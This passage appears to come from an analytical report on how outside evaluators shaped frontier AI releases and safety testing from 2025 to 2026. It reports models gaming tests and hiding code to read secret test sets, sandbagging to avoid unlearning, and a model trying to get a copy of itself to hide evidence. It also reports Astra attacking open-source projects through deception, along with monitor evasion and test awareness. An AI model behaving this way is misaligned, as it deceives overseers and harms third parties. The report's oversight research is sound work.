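Anthropic voluntarily made Apollo's verdict prominent by printing Apollo's summary verbatim, including the advice against deployment. Fortune (2025) reported the advice two days after the launch and contrasted Anthropic's full safety report with Google and OpenAI reports that critics had faulted for being late or missing. Anthropic also gave Apollo permission to publish the comparison in June, even though it was only partly flattering. Anthropic later gave METR Apollo's private report, which contained some additional details.

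That Anthropic published the advice is fairly good evidence that it was willing to let the public see an unfavourable result, and that Apollo was free enough to give one. A company that used evaluators only for good publicity would probably have left the advice out, or reduced it to a line about useful outside feedback. Publication is much weaker evidence that the result affected the release. By then, Anthropic could say that the advice applied to an old version and that it had largely fixed the main fault, so publishing was less damaging than an equally bad report on the model it was selling would have been.

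The publication showed people outside Anthropic that, when strongly nudged, the released version schemed about as much as the one Apollo had advised against. Without Apollo, they would have had only Anthropic's word that the early version's problem came largely from obeying system prompts and that the final model behaved roughly like others.

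## OpenAI's response to outside recommendations on gpt-oss

Anthropic could still have retrained or withdrawn Claude Opus 4 when Apollo published its results on the released version, but OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b once it had released them on 5 August 2025. These are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download them and run or change them on their own computers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that attackers could retrain such a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

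OpenAI had planned to launch gpt-oss in mid-July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release so that staff could do more safety testing and review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). In a post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, he wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Outside advice could therefore make gpt-oss safer only if OpenAI acted on it before the launch.

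### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss by training it further. Developers of open-weight models had often estimated possible harm by measuring how reliably the released version refused unsafe requests, but that measure is of little use when an attacker can train the refusals away. The OpenAI team called its method malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

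Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High danger threshold, and with open-weight models from other developers. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests and slightly better than the other open models on some biology tests. Those other open models had not had the same malicious training, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking.

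### Reviewing a method without running the tests

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to judge this method: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI later said that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for experiments on this scale, so having outsiders check its methods was more productive than having them repeat the work. The argument is reasonable, since METR could hardly have matched OpenAI's training tools.

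The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies developing advanced AI, calls this kind of work a methodology review. The reviewer accepts the developer's general framework and asks whether the tests measure what the developer claims. In direct testing, outsiders either rerun the developer's tests or run their own, as METR did with GPT-5 that same month. The Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch errors that only show up when someone runs the test. If a scoring program marked correct answers as wrong, for example, a reviewer could approve the test's design without learning that the model's score was too low.

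METR (2025) published its account of the review in October, eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI had given the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, and an hour to question the OpenAI researchers. METR does not mention any access to gpt-oss itself, so it apparently gave all its advice without using the model, though SecureBio did test a fine-tuned version. A donor who counted only METR's pre-deployment access to models would miss this case, although it has the most detailed public record so far of a company acting on METR's advice.

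OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Suggestions had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and be about elicitation or additional tests. They also had to be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed suggestions about safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### What OpenAI adopted

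The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. Its model card lists ten adopted items. Several concern ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to work out what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure.

| Recommendation OpenAI lists as adopted | What mainly changed | One of METR's urgent items |
|---|---|---|
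| State what resources a less well-equipped attacker would have | Write-up | Yes |
| Clarify the danger criteria and the role of ProtocolQA | Write-up, plus a rerun of o3 | Yes |
| Check that ProtocolQA results are reliable | Training data and tests | Yes |
| Show how scores change with more attempts | Analysis | Yes |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Analysis and write-up | Yes |
| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Training data | Yes |
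| Update the virology test | Test | No |
| Explain how the expert scores were calculated | Write-up | No |
| Try better scaffolding in hacking tests | Experiment | No |
| Check the fine-tuning settings | Possibly the experiment | No |

About half of the adopted items changed, or could have changed, how OpenAI trained or tested the model. For the fine-tuning settings, OpenAI says only that it made changes "when necessary". The rest mostly added analysis or made the paper clearer. A clearer paper helps outsiders judge the result but does not make the test more likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

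METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR counted eight. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of its seven suggestions on elicitation but only two of its six proposals for additional tests. OpenAI met one of three requests for other information and did not adopt the one suggestion about safeguards, which METR considered a low priority.

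The difference between eight and nine probably comes from the request for clear criteria. METR wanted to know what results would make OpenAI classify a model as High, and why. OpenAI lists this as done because it clarified the criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required test. METR considered the request only partly met, because OpenAI had still not published clear criteria or explained how it chose them.

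The source of the other adopted items is less clear. METR's count includes three less urgent recommendations that METR does not name, so it may have suggested up to three of the last four items in the table. The published totals also seem slightly inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones, that leaves the other reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. Perhaps two reviewers made the same suggestion and only one considered it urgent.

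### What OpenAI turned down

OpenAI gives public reasons for rejecting three recommendations, all of which reviewers had marked as urgent. None of the three matches any of METR's six urgent items, so SecureBio or Kang probably made them, or at least considered them urgent.

One recommendation that OpenAI declined was to use "best-of-N" scaffolding in every test, which means letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. OpenAI said that it had already done part of this work elsewhere and expected little benefit from rerunning everything, so its refusal was a judgement about how to spend limited time. Its expectation had some support, since none of the additional methods it tried in the hacking tests raised scores by more than four percentage points. But Wallace and colleagues name a version of best-of-N among the methods that might have improved performance, and say that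 their simple scaffolds may have led them to underestimate the model.

Another reviewer recommended removing ProtocolQA from the danger criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a safety signal no other test provided and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. METR had instead asked OpenAI to check the test and justify its use. OpenAI could not have fully satisfied everyone, so rejecting a recommendation does not always mean that a company ignored its reviewers.

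In the last of the three recommendations, the reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate how much an attacker could accomplish by using a stronger closed model for most of the work and gpt-oss whenever the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all the harmless questions it used as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks. This is a fair objection to the proposed test, but it leaves the danger of combining models unmeasured.

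By OpenAI's count, it did not adopt eleven recommendations, which leaves eight without a published explanation. OpenAI did explain its decisions to METR privately.

### Which changes could have affected the release

METR concentrated on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert score. If the extra training data had raised the fine-tuned gpt-oss above that score, OpenAI would have lost an important piece of evidence that the model was below High. OpenAI could not have relied on safeguards to compensate, because an attacker could train them away. Under its own framework, it would have had a strong reason to hold the model back.

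The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also written a new test from laboratory procedures that were not available online, so a model could not have memorised them. No model reached this test's benchmark of 36.4%, which about a fifth of the experts exceeded. The additional experiments supported the release of gpt-oss, although different results could have given OpenAI a reason not to release it.

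One recommendation that OpenAI adopted made the release easier to justify. METR had asked for checks on ProtocolQA, and it reports that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problem and reran the test on all the models. The correction was right, but it made the models look less capable. This example shows that a reviewer can influence a company's evidence without making the company more cautious.

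The request for clear criteria may have mattered more than any single experiment, because the experiments could change the decision only if OpenAI knew what result would count as too dangerous. OpenAI told METR that it makes its decisions through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had set them.

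The choice of threshold can determine whether a model passes a test. OpenAI reports two expert scores for one multiple-choice biology test. Every model it tested beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Without knowing which thresholds OpenAI used, outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to High, or whether any of the adopted recommendations could have moved it there.

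### Adoption as a measure of influence

A record like this is much better evidence of influence than access alone. Showing METR a draft would have taken OpenAI little effort, even if it had intended to change nothing. OpenAI could also benefit from the review whether or not it took the advice. Its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, mentioned the outside experts and called the work "a step forward in setting new safety standards". A list of adopted recommendations links specific advice to changes that readers can look for in the published paper. The refusals are useful too, because they show where the company disagreed or stopped listening.

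The percentage adopted is still a poor measure, because companies can adopt the easy recommendations first. Rewriting a paragraph about the attacker's budget counts as much as designing a new biology test. OpenAI did not just choose the least important advice, since by METR's count it implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11. But the 14-day limit had already excluded anything that would take longer, and the guidelines excluded advice against releasing the weights. A reviewer who believed OpenAI needed six more months of tests could not have listed that as a recommendation, so OpenAI never had to refuse it.

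The company also decides which recommendations count as adopted. METR's separate account is valuable partly because it disagrees with OpenAI's on one important item. SecureBio and Kang do not seem to have published similar accounts, so readers have only OpenAI's word on their recommendations. A company could also count advice as adopted when it matched existing plans. Both OpenAI and METR treat the extra training data on laboratory errors as a response to METR's recommendation, but Wallace and colleagues say they added it because their first experiments had shown this to be the model's weakest area compared with experts. METR may have suggested the data first, or OpenAI may already have been about to add it.

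The list could also understate the reviewers' influence. If their advice helped persuade Altman to postpone the launch, they affected the release date as well as the tests. The postponement left more than three weeks before the launch, enough for 14 business days of work. But neither OpenAI nor METR has publicly connected the review with the delay, and Altman may have wanted the time for other checks.

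Comparing the draft METR reviewed with the published paper would help determine how much the reviewers changed the paper. METR had included part of such a comparison in its discussion of the danger criteria. OpenAI, which had to approve METR's text, asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR removed it, and says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

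## METR's tests from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 5.5

METR advised on gpt-oss without using the model, but it did test GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after gpt-oss, on 7 August 2025. METR could also read samples of GPT-5's reasoning traces, the written record of its chain of thought. OpenAI also answered METR's "assurance checklist", a set of questions about how the company had trained GPT-5 and what its staff knew about the model.

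According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), having an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

METR had mostly asked what o3 could do, but it also asked whether GPT-5 or slightly better successors could cause a catastrophe. It concluded that they were unlikely to do so by automating AI research or through "rogue replication", which is much the same danger it had tested GPT-4 for. METR counted a successor as slightly better if the gain was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5 and there was no important change in the model's design or in the tools it could use. Including successors partly addressed METR's own objection that tests just before a launch come too late.

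METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, according to Lucas Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation for METR on the forum LessWrong. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had six days to deal with it before the launch.

### What a test score cannot show

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explained how the traces and the checklist support its conclusions. OpenAI launched this coding model on 19 November 2025 (*Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max*, 2025). The main test result was a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, slightly longer than GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes.

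To calculate a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may also be well above or below 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

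If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had recognised METR's tasks and failed the longer ones on purpose, its time horizon would have looked the same as if it had lacked the ability. METR thought the model could easily have recognised the tasks, so it looked for signs of this in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. It reviewed 30 by hand and used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check the others. The monitor flagged seven, and METR's staff judged them all to be false alarms.

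Clean reasoning traces are reassuring only if the model writes down what it is really considering. If OpenAI had penalised the model for writing about deception, the model might have learned to deceive without writing about it. OpenAI said on the checklist that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Because METR relied partly on the traces to interpret the score, its interpretation also depended partly on trusting that statement.

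Other answers dealt with a problem METR had faced with o3, which is that a developer can usually get better performance from its model than an outsider can. OpenAI said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. It also said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that METR's measurements fitted the trend OpenAI expected from the computing power it had used. Finally, OpenAI said it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let the model do security-critical work without some human oversight, which made it less likely that the model had tampered with the evidence.

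METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify any of them, but they are still more useful than having no statements at all. Without the checklist, OpenAI could have left out a much better scaffold without saying anything false, whereas now it would have had to give METR a wrong answer in writing. That should discourage deliberate concealment, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes, such as an employee answering for a team whose work they don't know well.

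METR called its evidence against deliberate deception weak. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would miss some real ones. METR wanted to read traces from all its main tests in future.

### Two weeks in November 2025

METR's published log of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much can go wrong in a short test. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a version with visible reasoning the next day. A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the checklist on 10 November. OpenAI did not tell METR that the second checkpoint was the final one until 11 November. The next day, it warned METR that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests.

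METR ran the tests again after it was warned of the bug, and its main results come from those later runs. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, two days after learning of the bug and five days before the launch. METR says measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up access, repair broken runs and check for cheating. It had already done some of this with the earlier checkpoints, but the rerun must still have been hurried. METR had access for two weeks, but it spent less time than that on the results it published.

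The estimate had a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes, but METR's conclusion did not depend on the exact number. When METR removed seven tasks that seemed broken, the estimate rose to about three and a half hours. The other scaffolds it tried, including OpenAI's own, seemed to do worse. With those seven tasks removed and cheating counted as success, the estimate was about 5 hours and 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

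METR then estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months if progress stayed on trend. It allowed for OpenAI already using similar models internally 60 days before the launch, and used a value near the top of its calculated range. This gave a worst case of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. METR considered anything below 20 hours too low for either of its two catastrophic scenarios, partly because AI agents tend to do worse in messy real situations than on tests. It concluded that the risk from OpenAI's models over those six months was very low as long as progress stayed on trend.

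Access to OpenAI's private information helped METR in a way that more testing could not. METR had chosen the 60-day figure itself, and OpenAI later gave it confidential information about this, which made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers cannot check that information, so they have to trust METR on this point.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR considerably more for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, than it had earlier. METR received the final checkpoint, access to the raw chain of thought, and a "railfree" version of the model (apparently one without the usual safeguards). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, updated answers to questions about risk, and information about incidents involving the model inside the company. METR gave no dates for its testing.

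Despite this, METR could not properly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated too much. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a secret test set contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate then depended on what METR did with the cheating.

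| How METR counted cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes | About 11 hours |
| Leaving out the attempts | Not given | About 71 hours |
| As success | About 3 hours 50 minutes | More than 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could. Excluding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

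METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, partly because it had too few long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, but these were still only 31 of 228. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this set. With so few long tasks, losing a handful to cheating can change the result greatly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

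Even so, METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this view on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together, these suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

This is a weaker basis than the one METR had in November. One of the main reasons to test a model is to detect whether it breaks the trend, and the trend itself is of little help with that. The benchmark scores could reveal such a break, but they came from the company whose model METR was assessing. METR had more access than before, but its conclusion rested less on its own measurements. The conclusion was probably still right, since a model that could fully automate AI research would be hard to mistake for an ordinary improvement.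 But OpenAI's staff could have reached the same conclusion from the same scores.

### When bad behaviour is reassuring

The information about incidents was more useful. METR focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, but it also noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

METR considered it reassuring that OpenAI had found and disclosed these problems. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught clumsy cheating and attempts at concealment, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR credited OpenAI with widely monitoring its internal use of the model, telling METR about incidents, and not training against the chain of thought.

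METR accepted that, by this argument, it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. It said an outsider running a traditional pre-deployment test could not tell whether a model behaves better or hides its behaviour better, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI could report only the incidents it had noticed, so the list gives little indication of how much it had missed. Catching small incidents is evidence that the monitoring works against small incidents, and METR had to extrapolate to larger ones.

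### The note on independence

METR put a "Note on independence" at the top of its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked on both under a standard non-disclosure agreement. As with GPT-5, it needed OpenAI's approval for the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

METR defends this arrangement because it thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence and can reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would review the report for confidentiality and intellectual property, not to approve METR's conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. The same was true of GPT-5, where Sato says METR removed details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, and some background on the interim report.

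However, the understanding was only informal. METR points out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on information not yet public. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on METR to provide.

The warning matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the earlier models. METR could publish its test results freely once the model was public, but those results were inconclusive, and its conclusion relied partly on scores OpenAI had shared. If those scores were still confidential and had supported the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion. OpenAI had no such right over METR's report on o3, for which METR had less information. METR therefore learned more from the deeper access but had less freedom to publish what it learned.

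In September 2026, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5's effect on AI research under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, according to METR (2026). METR drafted a summary for the system card, and Anthropic could review it and edit the wording as well as remove confidential information. METR signed off on the final text and could refuse to put its name to a version it disagreed with. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from the report METR wrote after working inside the company from August to October 2026, and that it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

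### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5.5

METR's tests of Anthropic's models in 2026 are less well documented than its tests of OpenAI's. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public chart of time horizons on 8 May. The same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which suggests that the model had reached or passed that limit.

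METR does not list a separate evaluation report on Mythos Preview, and there seems to be no public account of how long it had the model or on what terms. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates one of METR's broader risk assessment exercises to February and March 2026, so METR may have received the model as part of that. The case shows that METR's list of reports does not cover every model it has had access to. METR also warns against treating its published time horizons as a complete record, because it has limited capacity and sometimes skips important models.

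METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API for ten business days and tested it on five difficult tasks. One was a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, with tighter limits than the original. Another tested how well Claude could reason about conceptual arguments.

In what it called a preliminary evaluation, METR examined whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not check whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policies, or assess whether the model's aims matched its developers' intentions.

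Anthropic used the result a little more broadly. In the system card, it said that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research staff, and that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". Anthropic did not claim that METR had certified its compliance, but a reader who saw only that last statement could easily mistake the outside testing for a check on Anthropic's policy. METR says its work was not such a check.

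### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking, so outside influence over its release would have mattered more than for any other model in this period.

METR lists no evaluation report on Astra, and there seems to be no public evidence that it tested the model before release. METR could have had access without publishing a report, as happened with Mythos Preview. It was also busy with its work inside Anthropic, which had begun on 12 August.

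Apollo Research tested Astra for only three days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had a near-final version and could read the chain of thought for two of those days. It used six simulated environments to look for deception and sabotage. In one, the model had to label data for research on AI model welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, though, it repeated a false claim to a person or withheld a correction.

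Despite the large drop, Apollo did not think the low rates of misbehaviour were substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because of the short window and because Astra's reasoning often showed that it knew it was being tested. It did so in about 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest, compared with about 28% for GPT-5.5 at the first of these settings.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a more worrying result. It gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source projects that were not part of the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive developers, and first made useful contributions to win their trust. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in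 500. Another AI model simulated all the targets, and Astra often considered that they might be fake, so AISI could not tell whether it would attack real ones.

OpenAI published the system card and launched the model while AISI was still running experiments on this question, so it evidently did not think the answer was worth waiting for. It had some reason for confidence, because the public version had extra safeguards and Astra had done better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests of whether a model respects limits. The security firm Gray Swan also found Astra harder to manipulate with instructions hidden in documents and web pages. But AISI had found a serious problem, and no one yet knew how serious it was.

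Astra also fits the pattern METR warned about in June fairly closely. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought and much better at controlling what it wrote there. Among reasoning traces of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall and says it has mostly seen Astra evade monitors when told to. That may be correct, but METR said outsiders could not check this kind of claim without deep access to internal systems.

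### Whether deeper access affected releases

None of METR's published results from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 5.5 gave a company a strong reason to hold back a model. METR judged that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of the kinds it studied, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. As with the earlier tests, OpenAI would have launched these models whether or not it cared what METR thought. There is no public record of either company attributing a delay or a new safeguard to any of these five tests.

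The timing also makes it unlikely that METR's tests had a large effect on the launch dates. METR's interim report on GPT-5 came six days before the launch, and its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came five days before that model's launch. OpenAI could have postponed either launch, but it does not seem to have planned for that. When a bug threatened METR's results in November, METR reran its tests and the model still came out a week later.

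Deeper access gave METR a better basis for what it told the public. In April 2025, it could not say whether o3 was hiding abilities. Seven months later, it could say that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max probably wasn't, and explain which transcripts it had read and which of OpenAI's statements it was relying on. Readers who distrust OpenAI can see which parts of the argument would fail if those statements were false. METR therefore influenced what people know about these models. However, the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that more access does not always lead to a firmer conclusion.

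METR probably also influenced what OpenAI discloses to evaluators. METR wrote the checklist that OpenAI answered for two models in 2025, and in June 2026 OpenAI was still answering a later set of METR's questions. OpenAI might have shared some of this anyway, but it probably would not have answered those particular questions if METR had not asked them. The questions may also affect how OpenAI trains its models, because a company that expects to be asked whether it has trained a model to hide its reasoning has one more reason not to do so. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much that reason matters.

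## Apollo Research's short windows with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra produced only weak evidence, partly because the model often recognised the tests. Apollo had already faced short access and test recognition with two Claude models. It published good results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, but included a warning about how to interpret them. It declined to give any assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026.

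### A good result for Sonnet 4.5

Apollo and the British institute AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, where the section on outside testing dates AISI's access to 22 September but gives no date for Apollo's. The figure for Apollo is plausible but not well documented, though Anthropic does say that both organisations sent it their first findings "on fairly short notice".

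Apollo describes its version of the model as an early snapshot, while Anthropic says it shared late ones. Anthropic found no significant differences between these snapshots and the released model in the behaviour the two organisations studied. If that is right, Apollo's results applied to the released model much better than its results for the early Claude Opus 4 did.

Apollo's findings were mostly favourable. Sonnet 4.5 never used strategic deception in Apollo's main comparison, whereas other models did so in up to 12% of cases, depending on the task. It could scheme, but did so rarely and only when Apollo strongly prompted it to pursue a goal that rewarded covert action. Apollo never saw it escalate its attempts on its own initiative, as the early version of Opus 4 had. However, Apollo found evidence that Sonnet 4.5 would deliberately do badly when the surrounding text suggested that a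 high score would lead its developers to make it unlearn an ability.

But Sonnet 4.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it was facing a test of honesty or alignment, and it was often right. Apollo found unambiguous references to such tests 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest in runs where it showed this awareness. Apollo therefore could not rule out that the awareness partly caused the low rates of deception.

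### Why recognising a test matters

A model that behaves well only because it has spotted a test can look safer than it is, as researchers warned in Fortune (2025). Suppose a model deceives people in 12% of the situations it believes are real and in none it believes are tests. If it recognises 58% of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a deception rate of about 5%, less than half the true rate. Apollo measured 0% for Sonnet 4.5. If both of Apollo's figures describe the same tasks, the awareness the model stated probably can't explain the whole improvement. Either Sonnet 4.5 really was less deceptive, or it also recognised tests without mentioning it.

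Anthropic had the same difficulty in its own tests. In about 13% of the conversations produced by its automated auditor, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because something about the scenario seemed suspicious. Anthropic added a filter that rejected obviously unrealistic messages before they reached the model. The filter reduced awareness of being tested by about a quarter and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

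Anthropic also looked inside Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activity associated with recognising a test. These patterns grew stronger during training and made the model more likely to behave well. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model behaved worse, but its highest rates of bad behaviour were still lower than those of earlier models. Anthropic said the model behaved much the same in early use by staff and outside customers as in tests.

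The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also doubted that awareness was the main explanation. The model improved even on tests that looked exactly like situations it could meet in ordinary use, which it could not have recognized as tests. Together, these arguments make a fairly good case that Sonnet 4.5 was safer than its predecessors, but they do not show how much of Apollo's 0% came from better behavior.

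Apollo was also poorly placed to find out whether Sonnet 4.5 had really improved. Outside evaluators often have only what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, which means they can query the model and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought, but cannot examine or alter its internal activity. The strongest evidence of real improvement came from Anthropic's own experiments.

### No assessment for Opus 4.6

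Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and another on Monday 26 January, ten days before. Anthropic does not say how long Apollo tested them. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest.

In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said it had found no "egregious misalignment" in preliminary testing, but that the model had often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It told readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

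Apollo did not specify the experiments, but a comment by its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, gives some idea of what was missing. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that it was getting harder to tell a model that is "genuinely aligned" from one that is responding to the test. Apollo was working on measures that would hold up better when models are aware of being tested, as well as harder tests for scheming, and was hiring people for both. The better tests were therefore unfinished, so lack of time was not the only thing keeping Apollo from running them.

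Evaluators building such tests would probably have to write new scenarios, run them many times, read the model's reasoning to see how it recognized them as tests, and revise them. They would then have to run the same scenarios on older models for comparison. This is hard to do in ten days, especially if the second checkpoint behaves differently from the first.

More time might not have been enough without better material. Anthropic gave its automated auditor a small library of internal documents, code and transcripts of real high-stakes work at the company, expecting the transcripts to help the auditor write scenarios that a model could hardly distinguish from real use. An outside evaluator can do the same only if the company shares such records.

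When Apollo's statement caused alarm, Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, replied that awareness of being tested probably came from tests that shared easily recognisable language and components. He may be right, but that would support Apollo's decision. If the model recognised the tests by how they were written, Apollo needed different ones before it could say much about the model.

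### Awareness that a model does not mention

AISI also tested Opus 4.6, which rarely remarked on the tests. But when AISI directly asked each model to tell simulated conversations from real ones, Opus 4.6 did better than the two older models.

| AISI's measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being in an evaluation | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
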